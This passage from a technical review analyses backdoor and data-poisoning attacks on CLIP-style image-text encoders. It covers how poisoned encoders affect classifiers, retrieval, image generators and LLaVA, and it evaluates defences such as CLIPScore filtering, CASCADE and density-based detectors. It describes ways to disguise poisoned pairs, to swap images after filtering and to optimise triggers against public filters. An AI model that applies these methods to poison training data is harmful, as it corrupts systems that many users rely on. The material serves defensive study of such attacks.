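Li and colleagues disguised *BadCLIP++* further by changing both the pictures and the wording to evade their own filter, which compares each pair with the rest of the dataset. The filter then caught only 1 percent of the poisoned pairs, but the disguise also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87 to 8 percent. Disguise weakened another attack less, which targets searches that combine a picture with text. Two alternative phrasings were enough to hide most of its poisoned pairs, and it still succeeded 16 percent of the time after filtering.

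*BadCLIP++* made its comparison by fine-tuning a model that could already distinguish well-matched pairs from badly matched ones. In training from scratch, a half-true caption would become less effective only after the model had learned to recognise the true half, so the attacker could lose more or less than the 36 points measured here.

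## What a poisoned encoder does to the systems built on it

A trained CLIP model provides an embedding for each image, an embedding for each text, and a similarity between the two. Few systems use all three. A false association harms a system only if it uses the part of the model that contains the association. For example, a classifier trained on image embeddings never runs the text encoder, so a fault in the text encoder cannot affect it.

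Most of the experiments described so far measured success by zero-shot classification or, for class-level poisoning, by retrieval. Their success rates don't necessarily carry over to other uses.

### Zero-shot classifiers and trained ones

Carlini and Terzis tested their poisoned models as zero-shot classifiers and with a linear classifier trained on the image embeddings. In targeted poisoning, the linear classifier was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot one was. With a backdoor, the trigger could fool the zero-shot classifier but not the linear one. They did not explain the difference.

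*BadCLIP++* later measured this gap for 13 attacks on OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP. These are the success rates for four of them:

| Backdoor | Zero-shot, ImageNet | Trained classifier, ImageNet | Trained classifier, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 97.0% | 0.2% | 23.4% |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 99.6% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| *BadCLIP* (the banana patch) | 98.8% | 76.0% | 8.1% |
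| *BadCLIP++* | 99.99% | 87.4% | 47.8% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so 8 percent there is no better than chance.

A likely explanation is that the two classifiers do nearly the same arithmetic with numbers from different places. For an image embedding z, they choose the class c that gives the highest value of

$$
\text{zero-shot: } z \cdot t_c \qquad\qquad \text{trained: } z \cdot w_c + b_c
$$

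Here $t_c$ is the embedding of the class description, while $w_c$ and $b_c$ are numbers learned from labelled photographs. The poisoned pairs move the embeddings of triggered images to where $z \cdot t_{\text{banana}}$ is high, but not close to the embeddings of banana photographs. Bansal and colleagues found that the two lay far apart. The developer computes $w_{\text{banana}}$ from photographs of real bananas without triggers, so the score it gives a triggered image depends largely on chance.

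Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) saw a similar separation in *Neural Antidote* when they plotted embeddings from a model poisoned with *BadCLIP*. The triggered images fell within the target class's zero-shot region but were clearly separate from real images of that class. The banana patch's built-in resemblance to real banana photographs would explain why it fools the trained classifier on ImageNet much more often than an ordinary patch does. Targeted poisoning may carry over for a related reason. A single photograph has no trigger that could form a separate cluster, so the simplest way to match it with basketball captions may be to place it among the basketball pictures. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

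A success rate of 0.2 percent also means only that the trained classifier rarely calls triggered images bananas; it may still mislabel them. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, which has no banana class, the classifier mislabeled 87 percent of images with the ordinary patch and gave 62 percent of all triggered images the same wrong digit. Its accuracy on clean images there is only about 59 percent, but the trigger clearly still had an effect.

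The result also depends on the model. In the *BadCLIP++* tests on other models, the ordinary patch worked through a trained classifier only 0.05 percent of the time on the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, but 31 to 51 percent of the time on ALBEF, FLAVA and UniCL, which have different designs.

### One poisoned model in several systems

*Beyond Native Success* reproduced five published attacks on a ViT-B/32 CLIP model that started from OpenAI's weights. It first ran each attack's own test, then froze the poisoned model and changed only the system that used it. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, with aeroplanes as the target.

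The five attacks were Carlini and Terzis's backdoor; the banana-patch *BadCLIP*; BadEncoder, which edits the image encoder's weights directly; *ToxicTextCLIP*, which poisons captions; and the *BadCLIP* of Bai and colleagues, which poisons prompts. A dash marks a combination that makes no sense, such as an image trigger in a system that takes only text.

| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Trained classifier | Image-text retrieval | Text reranking |
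|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% | – |
| *BadCLIP* (banana patch) | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% | – |
| Carlini and Terzis | 100% | 100% | 0.01% | – |
| *ToxicTextCLIP* | 9.7% | – | 0.09% | −2.5 points |
| *BadCLIP* (Bai) | 9.7% | 100% | 0.10% | – |

In reranking, the system scores a fixed list of candidates. The figure is the change in how often a target ranks first when the query contains the trigger.

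The first three backdoors worked almost perfectly in the classifiers trained here, while in the *BadCLIP++* experiments an ordinary patch rarely worked on the same version of CLIP. The dataset may explain the difference. The poisoning appears to have used CIFAR-10, in which case the captions were little more than ten class names. Training would then resemble ordinary supervised learning and could place the encoder's representations of triggered images among those of real aeroplanes. A developer who trains a classifier on an encoder poisoned through varied web captions should expect results closer to the *BadCLIP++* figures.

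The researchers combined the image encoder of one model with the text encoder of another to find out which encoder held each backdoor. For Carlini and Terzis's attack, a poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder gave a success rate of 99.99 percent, while the reverse combination gave 9.94 percent, which is chance. BadEncoder and the banana patch showed the same pattern. These backdoors are therefore entirely in the image encoder, whereas in Yang and colleagues' class-level poisoning either encoder alone could learn the false association.

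### Does retrieval escape?

An attacker could use a picture trigger against a search engine by uploading triggered pictures to the collection or by searching with one. The retrieval column suggests that picture triggers have no effect on search, and *Beyond Native Success* followed it up with 200 text searches for cars over 5,000 COCO photographs, 250 of them showing aircraft. All the attacks with picture triggers scored exactly zero. But this test put triggers only into the text queries, and those attacks have no text trigger, so nothing could have activated them.

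*BadCLIP++* used triggered pictures as queries and counted how often the first result belonged to the target. All the models had first gone through fine-tuning meant to remove backdoors. The banana-patch *BadCLIP* still succeeded 59 percent of the time on COCO and 99 percent on SBU, another collection of captioned photographs. The paper's own attack reached 97 and nearly 100 percent. Most other attacks stayed below 2 percent, but that may reflect the fine-tuning more than any resistance in retrieval.

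Retrieval can still be harder to attack than classification. A triggered picture must score higher than every real banana photograph in the collection to come first in a search for bananas, whereas a zero-shot classifier never compares it with other pictures.

### Triggers in the words of a query

*ToxicTextCLIP* did badly in all these tests, although it poisons captions and so might be expected to affect text queries. The researchers tried eight variants and chose the one that did best on the attack's own measure, which raised the share of triggered queries with a target in the top five from 7.5 to 21.5 percent. In reranking, however, the trigger lowered the share of queries with a target in first place by 5 points with this variant, compared with 2.5 points before.

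*Beyond Native Success* concludes that poisoned captions don't give an attacker control of the text encoder. The evidence for this is weak because the reproduced attack was never strong. The original attack, on models trained from scratch, was far more successful. Yang and colleagues' attack also worked with the image encoder frozen, so poisoned pairs can change how a text encoder represents a query.

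The researchers then built their own attack, BadTextTower, which edits the text encoder's weights so that a trigger word makes a query about cars behave like one about aeroplanes. The trigger raised the share of COCO searches with an aircraft in first place by 52.5 percentage points. In one search, the highest-ranked aircraft moved from position 886 to position 1. The attack had almost no effect on systems that use only the image encoder (0.17 percent).

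They also tested an image generator that makes several images and uses CLIP to select the best. The generator was clean, and CLIP selected from 500 groups of six finished images, each with one image showing the target. A clean CLIP selected the target 24.8 percent of the time, while the altered CLIP, given a triggered query, selected it every time. A poisoned encoder can therefore control the output of a generator that it had no part in training, provided the generator sometimes produces what the attacker wants. In this attack, however, the attacker supplies the altered CLIP, and nobody has achieved the same result by planting image-text pairs on the web.

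### Prompts trained on fixed encoders

Prompt tuning, or prompt learning, leaves both encoders unchanged and replaces words such as "a photo of a" in the class descriptions with a few trained vectors. This changes the $t_c$ in the zero-shot formula, so it can change how the system classifies triggered images even though the image embeddings stay the same.

Kong and colleagues used this as a defence. They searched for image changes that imitated a trigger, then trained a separate prompt for each class to resist them. On a model with the banana-patch backdoor, the attack success rate fell from 98.8 to 0.5 percent, and clean accuracy rose from 58.7 to 59.2 percent. The result shows that a classifier built on a poisoned image encoder can resist the backdoor. It may not extend to ordinary prompt tuning, because they trained the prompts specifically against imitation triggers.

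Prompt tuning can also introduce a backdoor into a clean model. In Bai and colleagues' *BadCLIP*, a small network generates a different prompt for each image, and the attacker trains this network to respond to a trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) considers a developer who outsources prompt tuning and receives a classifier poisoned this way. The encoders are unchanged, and the trigger works mainly by shifting the text embeddings, so a developer who inspects the encoders or their original training pairs won't find the backdoor.

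*Beyond Native Success* confirmed that Bai's attack needs both the poisoned prompts and the trigger. It succeeded every time with both, but only about 10 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance, with either one alone. The 100 percent success rate listed for it under trained classifiers is therefore puzzling, because a classifier that uses only image embeddings has no prompts. The figure probably comes from a system with the poisoned prompts still in place, since the attack's own test has a similar name and gives the same score.

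### Image encoders inside models that write text

Models that answer questions about pictures often contain an image encoder that somebody else trained. LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder and MiniGPT-4 uses one called EVA, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025). The developers of both models kept the encoder frozen, which means they left it unchanged while training the rest of the system, so any backdoor in it would have remained.

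Liu and Zhang showed that LLaVA-1.5 can inherit a backdoor from its CLIP encoder. They edited the encoder's weights so that adding a faint pattern to any image made the image's embedding resemble that of one target picture, such as a cat on a carpet. LLaVA then described the target in 100 percent of its captions for images with the pattern. On ordinary images, its average score across eight benchmarks fell by only 1.4 points. The backdoor also worked in the larger 13-billion-parameter LLaVA with no further training. With an unaltered encoder, an equally faint pattern produced the target in 25 percent of captions on average, so most of the effect came from the altered weights.

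It is less clear whether poisoned pairs could make an encoder represent triggered images much like a chosen target picture. Liu and Zhang poisoned two CLIP encoders with Carlini and Terzis's attack and with the banana-patch method, then measured how similar triggered images became to a target picture. The largest increase was from 0.232 to 0.265. Their own attack raised the similarity on LLaVA's encoder from about 0.29 to 0.85. They give two reasons for the difference. First, the contrastive loss compares images with captions using perhaps 512 numbers for each, which leaves out much of a picture's detail, while a text-writing model uses intermediate results from the encoder that can run to more than 40,000 numbers. Second, poisoned pairs tie the trigger to a label but don't fix the exact features of triggered images.

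But pair poisoning was never meant to pass this test. If LLaVA called every triggered picture a banana, the attack would have succeeded, even if the embeddings resembled no particular photograph of one. Liu and Zhang measured only the embeddings for these two attacks, so whether LLaVA would inherit them is unknown. The closest evidence comes from classifiers trained on the encoder's output for ordinary pictures, because LLaVA's developers trained its later parts on the same kind of output. That evidence suggests that an ordinary patch might only confuse LLaVA's descriptions, and that an attack using a patch designed to resemble its target would be more likely to carry over.

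LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 both date from 2023. Researchers still work with frozen encoders. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses one with LLaVA-1.6. But no published experiment seems to have tested a poisoned encoder in a current commercial model.

### Poisoning the later fine-tuning data

An attacker can also leave the encoder alone and poison the image-text pairs used to train the rest of the system to write. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this with clean-label pairs. To make a model describe dogs as cats, the attacker alters correctly described pictures of cats so that the encoder gives them the features of dogs. During fine-tuning, the model learns to write about cats when it receives dog features, and it later does the same for ordinary photographs of dogs. The attack can also teach the model to write persuasive but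 false descriptions of images.

Liu and Zhang measured an 86 percent success rate when they used *Shadowcast* to make a model mistake golden retrievers for cats, but only 3.4 percent when they tried to change its answers for pictures of all kinds. The attack therefore resembles class-level poisoning more than a backdoor. Unlike both, it relies on an encoder that works as intended, because the false association forms in the language model and the layers that connect it to the encoder. They had to repeat the poisoning for the larger LLaVA, whereas a poisoned encoder carried over unchanged.

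Lin and colleagues also kept the encoder frozen and taught LLaVA-1.6 a more general rule, which was to describe whatever appeared in one corner of the picture. Each poisoned picture had a small second picture in that corner and a caption describing only the small one. The attacker could then choose new false captions after training. To hide the small picture, the researchers used a public image encoder to find a faint pattern with features similar to the small picture's.

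Replacing the encoder's weights with a trusted copy would remove Liu and Zhang's backdoor but not the associations that these two attacks create. A developer has to check the fine-tuning pairs to guard against those, but in *Shadowcast* each description matches what a person sees in the picture.

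## Filtering pairs by whether image and caption agree

To get better models, dataset makers already discard most of the image-text pairs they collect. They usually decide which to keep by using an existing CLIP model to score how well each image and caption agree. The same check can remove poisoned pairs before training, at least when the caption doesn't fit the picture.

### How dataset makers choose their pairs

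*LAION-400M* (2021) describes a filter that embeds each image and its caption with a CLIP model and drops the pair if their cosine similarity is below 0.3, a threshold chosen after looking at examples. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset's larger successor, which used thresholds of 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest. These lower thresholds still removed about 90 percent of 50 billion candidate pairs.

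In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) set up a contest between filters. They supply 12.8 billion pairs from the web and a fixed training program, and contestants choose which pairs to keep. A filter's score is the resulting model's performance on 38 tests. The best of their own filters raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 percentage points over training on the whole pool. One of the simpler filters keeps the 30 percent of pairs with the highest image-caption similarity. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), that cutoff is 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one, so a threshold is meaningful only for a particular model.

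Other developers train a model specifically for filtering. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained one on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions and used it to keep the top 15 percent of DataComp's pool. They also found that a good classifier isn't necessarily a good filter. One model with ImageNet accuracy 30 percent below OpenAI's CLIP selected training data just as well.

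Similarity thresholds are still in use. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) keeps the top 70 percent of pairs by CLIP similarity before examining individual phrases. Some recent projects also replace the captions. *MONET* (2026) reduced 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million and used several vision-language models to write new captions for the remaining pairs. *TuringViT* (2026) generates several candidate captions for an image and scores them.

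Rewriting the captions should defeat the simplest attacks, because a new caption for a photograph of a dog will mention a dog whatever the attacker wrote. The attacker would then have to fool the captioning model through the picture. That may be possible if the captioning model has a poisoned image encoder, as in Liu and Zhang's experiments with LLaVA. Nobody seems to have measured how many poisoned pairs keep their effect after rewriting.

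### Why a good pair may not be a safe one

Developers judge these filters by the accuracy of models trained on the filtered data. A poisoned model usually classifies ordinary images as accurately as a clean model does, so a filter could win DataComp's contest while letting every poisoned pair through.

An attacker can also test pairs in advance, because the CLIP models used as filters are mostly public. *Backdooring Bias ($B^2$) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attack on image generators in which the attacker creates both the pictures and the captions. The average similarity between picture and caption was 0.33, and about 78 percent of the pairs passed LAION's threshold of 0.3, so the attacker only had to discard the rest. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), the attacker works a logo into existing pictures so that a generator trained on them adds the logo unprompted. This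 hardly changed how well the pictures matched their captions, so an attacker can start with pictures that score well. Both attacks target generators, but the training data for contrastive models goes through the same kind of filter.

The filter may also have scored a different picture from the one the model trains on. This happened when Carlini and colleagues replaced pictures in LAION-400M after the originals had passed the similarity test. The list of links did not show that the new pictures would fail it. A developer could catch such pairs by recomputing the scores after downloading. Gadre and colleagues publish SHA-256 hashes of DataComp's images, which would reveal a replacement directly.

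### If the filtering model is itself poisoned

If the model used as a filter has learned to associate a certain patch with bananas, it will give images with that patch a high similarity to captions about bananas. It will therefore keep the poisoned pairs and may even score them higher than clean ones.

Fang and colleagues note that most large public datasets, including LAION-5B and DataComp-1B, depend on OpenAI's CLIP. A backdoor in CLIP could therefore weaken the filtering of many datasets at once, and outsiders can't inspect CLIP's training pairs. The birthday-cake pattern that Huang and colleagues recovered from an OpenCLIP model suggests that a public model can pick up such a weakness even without an attacker.

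Fang and colleagues tested how bad training data affects a filter. They started with 10 million pairs from CC12M and gradually replaced them with unfiltered pairs from the web. The model's accuracy declined steadily, but its value as a filter dropped as soon as they had replaced a small portion. The replacements, which they call "poisoned" data, were ordinary web pairs with no shared false association. The experiment shows that filters are sensitive to noise, but gives little evidence of what a few hundred deliberately false pairs would do.

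Dataset makers don't have to rely on OpenAI's model, however. Fang and colleagues' best filter started from OpenAI's weights, but when they trained a filter without those weights, the ImageNet accuracy of a model trained on the filtered data fell only from 67.8 to 67.4 percent. The filter's own training set can also be much smaller than the dataset it filters, and so easier to check.

### A threshold that stopped class-level poisoning

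Yang and colleagues tried a similarity filter against their own class-level attack, in which captions about sheep go with pictures of aeroplanes. They measured cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) using a different version of pretrained CLIP from the one under attack. They suggest that a developer label a random sample of pairs by hand and use it to choose a threshold.

In Flickr-PASCAL, the distances between image and caption centred on about 0.75 for clean pairs and about 0.85 for poisoned pairs. Yang and colleagues removed every pair above 0.80 and fine-tuned on the rest. The average rank of the first aeroplane in a search for sheep went from 2 back to 49. The share of sheep searches with an aeroplane in the first five results fell from 86 to 0.8 percent, the same as for CLIP before any fine-tuning. Ordinary image retrieval was practically unchanged, with the right picture in the top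 ten for 97.0 percent of captions, compared with 97.1 percent for a cleanly trained model.

This was a fairly easy test because people wrote the Flickr-PASCAL captions specifically to describe the pictures, whereas web captions are often only loosely related to their images. On web data, more clean pairs would look like poisoned ones. Yang and colleagues also don't report how many clean pairs the filter removed, and a moderate loss might not show in the retrieval scores.

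Their threshold is lenient compared with ordinary curation. A distance of 0.80 is a similarity of 0.20, well below LAION's cutoff of 0.28, and a typical poisoned pair had a similarity of only about 0.15. The comparison is rough because LAION used another version of CLIP, but its filter would probably have kept most of these pairs out of LAION-5B. The experiments on CC3M also add their false pairs after the dataset's own filters have run. The success rates therefore apply to pairs that reach training, and an attacker who merely posts mismatched captions on the web would lose many of them to filtering.

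### What it costs to find 300 pairs in 3 million

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Poison recall is the share of poisoned pairs it removes, and the clean false positive rate is the share of clean pairs it removes by mistake.

Take a dataset of 3 million pairs, 300 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches all 300 but also removes 5 percent of the clean pairs. Five percent of 2,999,700 is about 150,000, so the developer discards 150,000 clean pairs to get rid of 300 poisoned ones. In general, if π is the poisoning rate, r the poison recall and f the clean false positive rate, the share of removed pairs that are really poisoned is

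$$
\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}
$$

In this case, only 0.2 percent of the removed pairs, or about one in 500, are poisoned. For even half of them to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly remove only 0.01 percent of clean pairs.

This rules out some uses of the filter. Checking 150,000 pairs by hand at ten seconds each would take more than 400 hours, and a pair's removal is weak evidence that its source is malicious. But a developer who only wants to delete the pairs may not mind. LAION discarded nine tenths of its candidates, and DataComp's experiments show that a smaller, more strictly filtered dataset can produce a better model. Deleting pairs matters more when they are the only examples of something rare.

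### How a score of 0.96 can cost half the dataset

Chen and colleagues tested CLIPScore against nine attacks on CC3M, with 0.5 percent of the pairs poisoned. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) averaged 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. CLIPScore still had to remove 46 percent of the clean pairs to catch every poisoned one.

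These results are compatible because AUROC averages over all the poisoned pairs, while the share of clean pairs removed in catching every poisoned one depends on the poisoned pair that is hardest to find. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 poisoned pairs look worse than every clean pair, and the last looks worse than only 54 percent of the clean pairs. The AUROC is then (999 + 0.54)/1,000, or about 0.9995. But any threshold strict enough to remove the last poisoned pair also removes the 46 percent of clean pairs that look worse than it does.

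A filter that doesn't have to catch every poisoned pair can discard far fewer clean ones. When Li and colleagues ran a CLIPScore filter that removed about 5 percent of clean pairs, it caught 97.4 percent of the poisoned pairs in an ordinary patch backdoor and all of those in a targeted poisoning attack. Whether 97.4 percent is enough depends on how many poisoned pairs remain. If there were 300 to begin with, about 8 would be left, probably too few for a backdoor. If there were 15,000, or 0.5 percent of a dataset of 3 million pairs, about 390 would be left, and Bansal and colleagues needed only 75. A filter can miss fewer pairs in a targeted poisoning attack, since Carlini and Terzis sometimes succeeded with three.

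### CASCADE, step by step

Chen and colleagues designed a detector called CASCADE to separate the pairs that CLIPScore confuses. The first of its two stages corrects a weakness of CLIPScore. Some pictures, such as abstract patterns, may have a low similarity to any caption, so a fixed threshold penalises them even if their captions are accurate.

CASCADE therefore estimates what similarity each picture should have to a suitable caption. A pretrained CLIP model turns the image into an embedding $x^e$ and the caption into an embedding $t^e$. A small network, taken from a model that writes captions, then converts the image embedding into a predicted caption embedding $\hat{t}^e$. The consistency score is the difference between two cosine similarities:

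$$
\Delta = \left|\,\mathrm{sim}(x^e,\hat{t}^e) - \mathrm{sim}(x^e,t^e)\,\right|
$$

The second similarity is the ordinary CLIPScore. For example, an abstract picture might have a similarity of 0.18 to its predicted caption and 0.17 to its real one, which gives a Δ of 0.01. A photograph of a dog might have a similarity of 0.30 to its predicted caption and 0.15 to a false caption about basketball, which gives a Δ of 0.15. Despite the name, a high consistency score means the image and caption disagree.

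Next, CASCADE sorts the pairs into three groups. It models the scores as a mixture of three bell curves and accepts a pair as clean if its probability of belonging to the lowest curve is above 0.8. The 100 pairs with the highest scores become a reference set of presumed poisons, and the rest remain undecided.

The second stage uses only the captions. Poisoned captions usually name the same target, so they resemble one another. For each undecided caption, CASCADE computes a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the caption's average cosine similarity to the reference captions. A caption about bananas gets a low score if most of the reference captions are also about bananas. CASCADE also scores each reference caption against the other 99.

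It then turns the score into a conformal p-value, which measures how ordinary the undecided caption would be among the reference captions. If α is its score, $\alpha_i$ is the score of the i-th reference caption and q is the number of reference captions, then

$$
p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}}{q+1}
$$

where # counts the reference captions that deviate at least as much as the new one. Suppose only two of the 100 do. Then p is 3/101, or about 0.03, so the caption would be unusual for a poisoned one. With a cut-off ε of 0.05, CASCADE accepts the pair as clean. If 40 reference captions deviated as much, p would be about 0.41, and CASCADE would remove the pair.

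This rule probably discards clean pairs about the target more often than other clean pairs. A real banana photograph with a banana caption is safe if the first stage accepts it, but if that stage leaves it undecided, its caption will look just like a poisoned one. Chen and colleagues don't report how many clean pairs are lost from each class.

### How well it detects poisoned pairs

CASCADE wrongly flagged an average of 5.79 percent of clean pairs when set to catch every poisoned one, and its average AUROC was 0.987. In the table, "clean loss" means this false positive rate.

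| Attack | CLIPScore: AUROC | CLIPScore: clean loss | CASCADE: AUROC | CASCADE: clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 0.996 | 34.1% | 0.9999 | 3.5% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 0.995 | 29.1% | 0.9999 | 3.2% |
| Yang and colleagues' attack | 0.992 | 55.1% | 0.9999 | 3.8% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 0.786 | 40.3% | 0.945 | 11.5% |
| *BadCLIP* (the banana patch) | 0.901 | 64.8% | 0.936 | 15.4% |
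| Average of all nine attacks | 0.961 | 45.8% | 0.987 | 5.8% |

CASCADE did worst on the two attacks whose images and captions seem to agree best. A label-consistent backdoor is meant to keep labels that match the images, and the banana patch makes an image resemble a banana to CLIP.

The density detector that Huang and colleagues proposed came second, with an average clean loss of 7.9 percent, but some of Chen and colleagues' figures for it can't be right. For the blended pattern, they list a clean loss of 3.33 percent at full recall. That would require every poisoned pair to look more suspicious than at least 96.67 percent of the clean ones, which would put the AUROC at 0.967 or higher, but they list 0.845. Given such errors, the difference between 5.8 and 7.9 percent is too small to settle which detector is better.

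A defender also can't pick the threshold that just catches every poisoned pair without knowing which pairs are poisoned. In a separate comparison that did not fix recall at 100 percent, CASCADE caught between 98.2 and 100 percent of the poisoned pairs from five attacks. That is still very good, but missing 1.8 percent of 15,000 poisoned pairs would leave about 265 in the data.

Chen and colleagues then built an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of CASCADE. They optimised a faint trigger that made CLIP place triggered pictures close to captions about the target, which weakens the first stage, and they varied the captions to weaken the second. The clean loss at full recall rose to 8.8 percent with the new trigger alone, to 11.0 percent with paraphrased captions, and to 11.4 percent with freshly written descriptions of the target.

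Those losses are about one and a half to two times the average for the nine original attacks, but lower than the 15.4 percent for *BadCLIP*, a 2024 attack that was not designed to evade CASCADE. The adaptive attack is therefore not the worst case. Its trigger was optimised against CLIP but not against the network that predicts the captions, which Chen and colleagues suspect is why the first stage still worked. An attacker who knew the defence could optimise the trigger against that network too, since it comes from a public captioning model.

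The tests also leave out half-true captions of the kind in *BadCLIP++*. That paper tried three filtering methods and found that they did not consistently detect backdoors whose images and text match. Multilingual data may also need its own caption predictor, according to Chen and colleagues, and about 60 percent of LAION-5B's pairs have captions in a language other than English or in no language that software could identify.

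### Does the guarantee hold?

CASCADE has a mathematical guarantee that the chance of accepting a poisoned pair as clean is at most ε. Chen and colleagues write that with ε set to 0.05, at most 5 percent of poisoned pairs can be accepted "even in the worst case".

The proof assumes that the candidate and the reference pairs are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and shuffling them would make no statistical difference. A poisoned candidate is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places when the captions are ranked by nonconformity, so its chance of being among the five most unusual is 5/101, just under 5 percent.

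But the reference pairs are not a random sample of the poisons, because CASCADE chooses the pairs whose images and captions disagree most. The remaining poisons agree better. Suppose 80 percent of the poisoned captions say only "a photo of a banana", and the other 20 percent mention a banana within an otherwise accurate description. The reference set will probably contain only captions of the first kind. Every mostly accurate caption may then differ from them more than they differ from one another, which gives it a p-value of 1/101. CASCADE would accept all of these captions, or 20 percent of the poisons, although ε is supposed to limit that share to 5 percent.

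Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their selection doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption, but they defend it as a reasonable approximation because at least 92 percent of the reference pairs were poisoned in the attacks they checked. However, the reference set in the banana example is 100 percent poisoned and still unrepresentative. They also don't report the poisoned share for the label-consistent backdoor, where the first stage has the least information to work with.

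The selection would do no harm if a caption's wording were unrelated to how poorly the caption matches its image. That may be nearly true in the standard attacks, where all the poisoned captions come from the same few templates, and this would explain the good results. The guarantee is least reliable against an attacker who varies the captions.

Even a valid guarantee would allow many poisoned pairs through. With 100 reference captions, p can never fall below 1/101, so an ε below that would reject every undecided pair. The strongest useful guarantee would therefore still allow about 1 percent of poisoned pairs through. Out of 15,000, that is 150, twice as many as Bansal and colleagues needed for a backdoor.

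The guarantee also covers only the undecided pairs, because CASCADE never tests those it accepted in the first stage. Some poisoned pairs evidently pass that stage, since the *BadCLIP* backdoor still worked 89 percent of the time in a model trained only on the accepted pairs.

The poisoning rate may matter more than any of this. Chen and colleagues tested rates from 0.3 to 10 percent, while Carlini and Terzis's attack needed only 0.01 percent. At 0.5 percent, about 363 of the 400 most inconsistent pairs in the ordinary patch attack were poisoned and 37 were clean. At 0.01 percent, with the same clean data, only about 7 poisoned pairs would be that inconsistent, alongside the same 37 clean ones. Only about 16 percent of these pairs would be poisoned, and CASCADE would have to go further down the list to fill its 100 places. The clean pairs it selected might be innocent mismatches, such as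 original captions paired with the placeholder images that dead links return.

CASCADE tolerates some contamination of this kind. When Chen and colleagues filled 80 percent of a 50-pair reference set with clean pairs, the AUROC stayed between 0.88 and 0.92. But with 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, the contamination would probably be worse than anything they tested. A targeted attack with three pairs would contribute at most three captions to the reference set.

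## Filtering pairs by how they relate to the rest of the dataset

A filter that compares each image only with its own caption can miss poisoned pairs whose image and caption seem to match. But the poisoned pairs all have to teach the model the same false association, which can set them apart from the clean pairs around them. Density detectors measure how crowded the embedding space is around each image. TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, compares each pair's neighbours and wording with those of the other pairs.

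### Why poisoned images have few close neighbours

The density detector of Huang and colleagues first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so that the model learns any backdoor the data contains. It then embeds every image with that model. A clean photograph of a dog ends up among other photographs of dogs, while images with a trigger form a region of their own.

For each image, the detector draws a random batch of 2,048 pairs and finds the image's nearest neighbours among their embeddings. If 0.01 percent of the dataset is poisoned, about four batches in five contain no other poisoned image. In those batches, a poisoned image's nearest neighbours are clean images some distance away, while a clean photograph of a dog still has other dogs nearby.

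The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, with k set to 16 in the experiments. On its own, this penalises clean pictures of rare subjects, which also have few close neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing an image's distance with the same distance for each of its neighbours:

$$
\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}
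$$

Here $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of the k nearest neighbours of image q, and $d_k(q)$ is the distance from q to the k-th of them.

With k = 3, a poisoned image might be 0.9 from its third-nearest neighbour, while its three nearest neighbours are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.45 from their own third-nearest neighbours. Dividing 0.9 by each of these distances gives ratios of 3, 3 and 2, and their mean, the SLOF, is 2.67. A clean image with a distance of 0.3, whose neighbours have distances of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.4, has ratios of 1, 1.2 and 0.75 and a SLOF of 0.98. A picture of a rare subject may also have a distance of 0.9, but if its neighbours are just as isolated, its SLOF is 1 and the detector does not flag it.

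A ratio of distances can understate a difference in crowding. If points are spread evenly along a line, tripling the radius of a search triples the number of points found. On a flat surface, it finds nine times as many, and in m dimensions $3^m$ times as many. An embedding may consist of 1,024 numbers, but the data around a given point usually varies in far fewer directions. The local intrinsic dimensionality estimates that smaller number from how fast the count of neighbours grows with distance. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to this power:

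$$
\mathrm{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{m_o}
$$

where $m_o$ is the estimated dimensionality around neighbour o. If it is 2 for every neighbour, the poisoned image's score rises from 2.67 to (9 + 9 + 4)/3, or 7.33, while the clean image's score stays at about 1. SLOF is the special case in which every $m_o$ is 1.

### What the density detector caught

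These are Huang and colleagues' results for DAO on CC3M. "Clean loss" is the share of clean pairs the detector removes when it catches 95 percent of the poisoned ones.

| Attack | ResNet-50: AUROC | ResNet-50: clean loss | ViT-B/16: AUROC | ViT-B/16: clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 0.999 | 0.3% | 0.953 | 30% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 0.999 | 0.03% | 0.845 | 72% |
| Patch on correctly captioned images | 0.971 | 11% | 0.708 | 80% |
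| Three triggers with different targets | 0.988 | 4% | 0.868 | 55% |
| One chosen image | 0.9996 | 0.06% | 0.982 | 7% |

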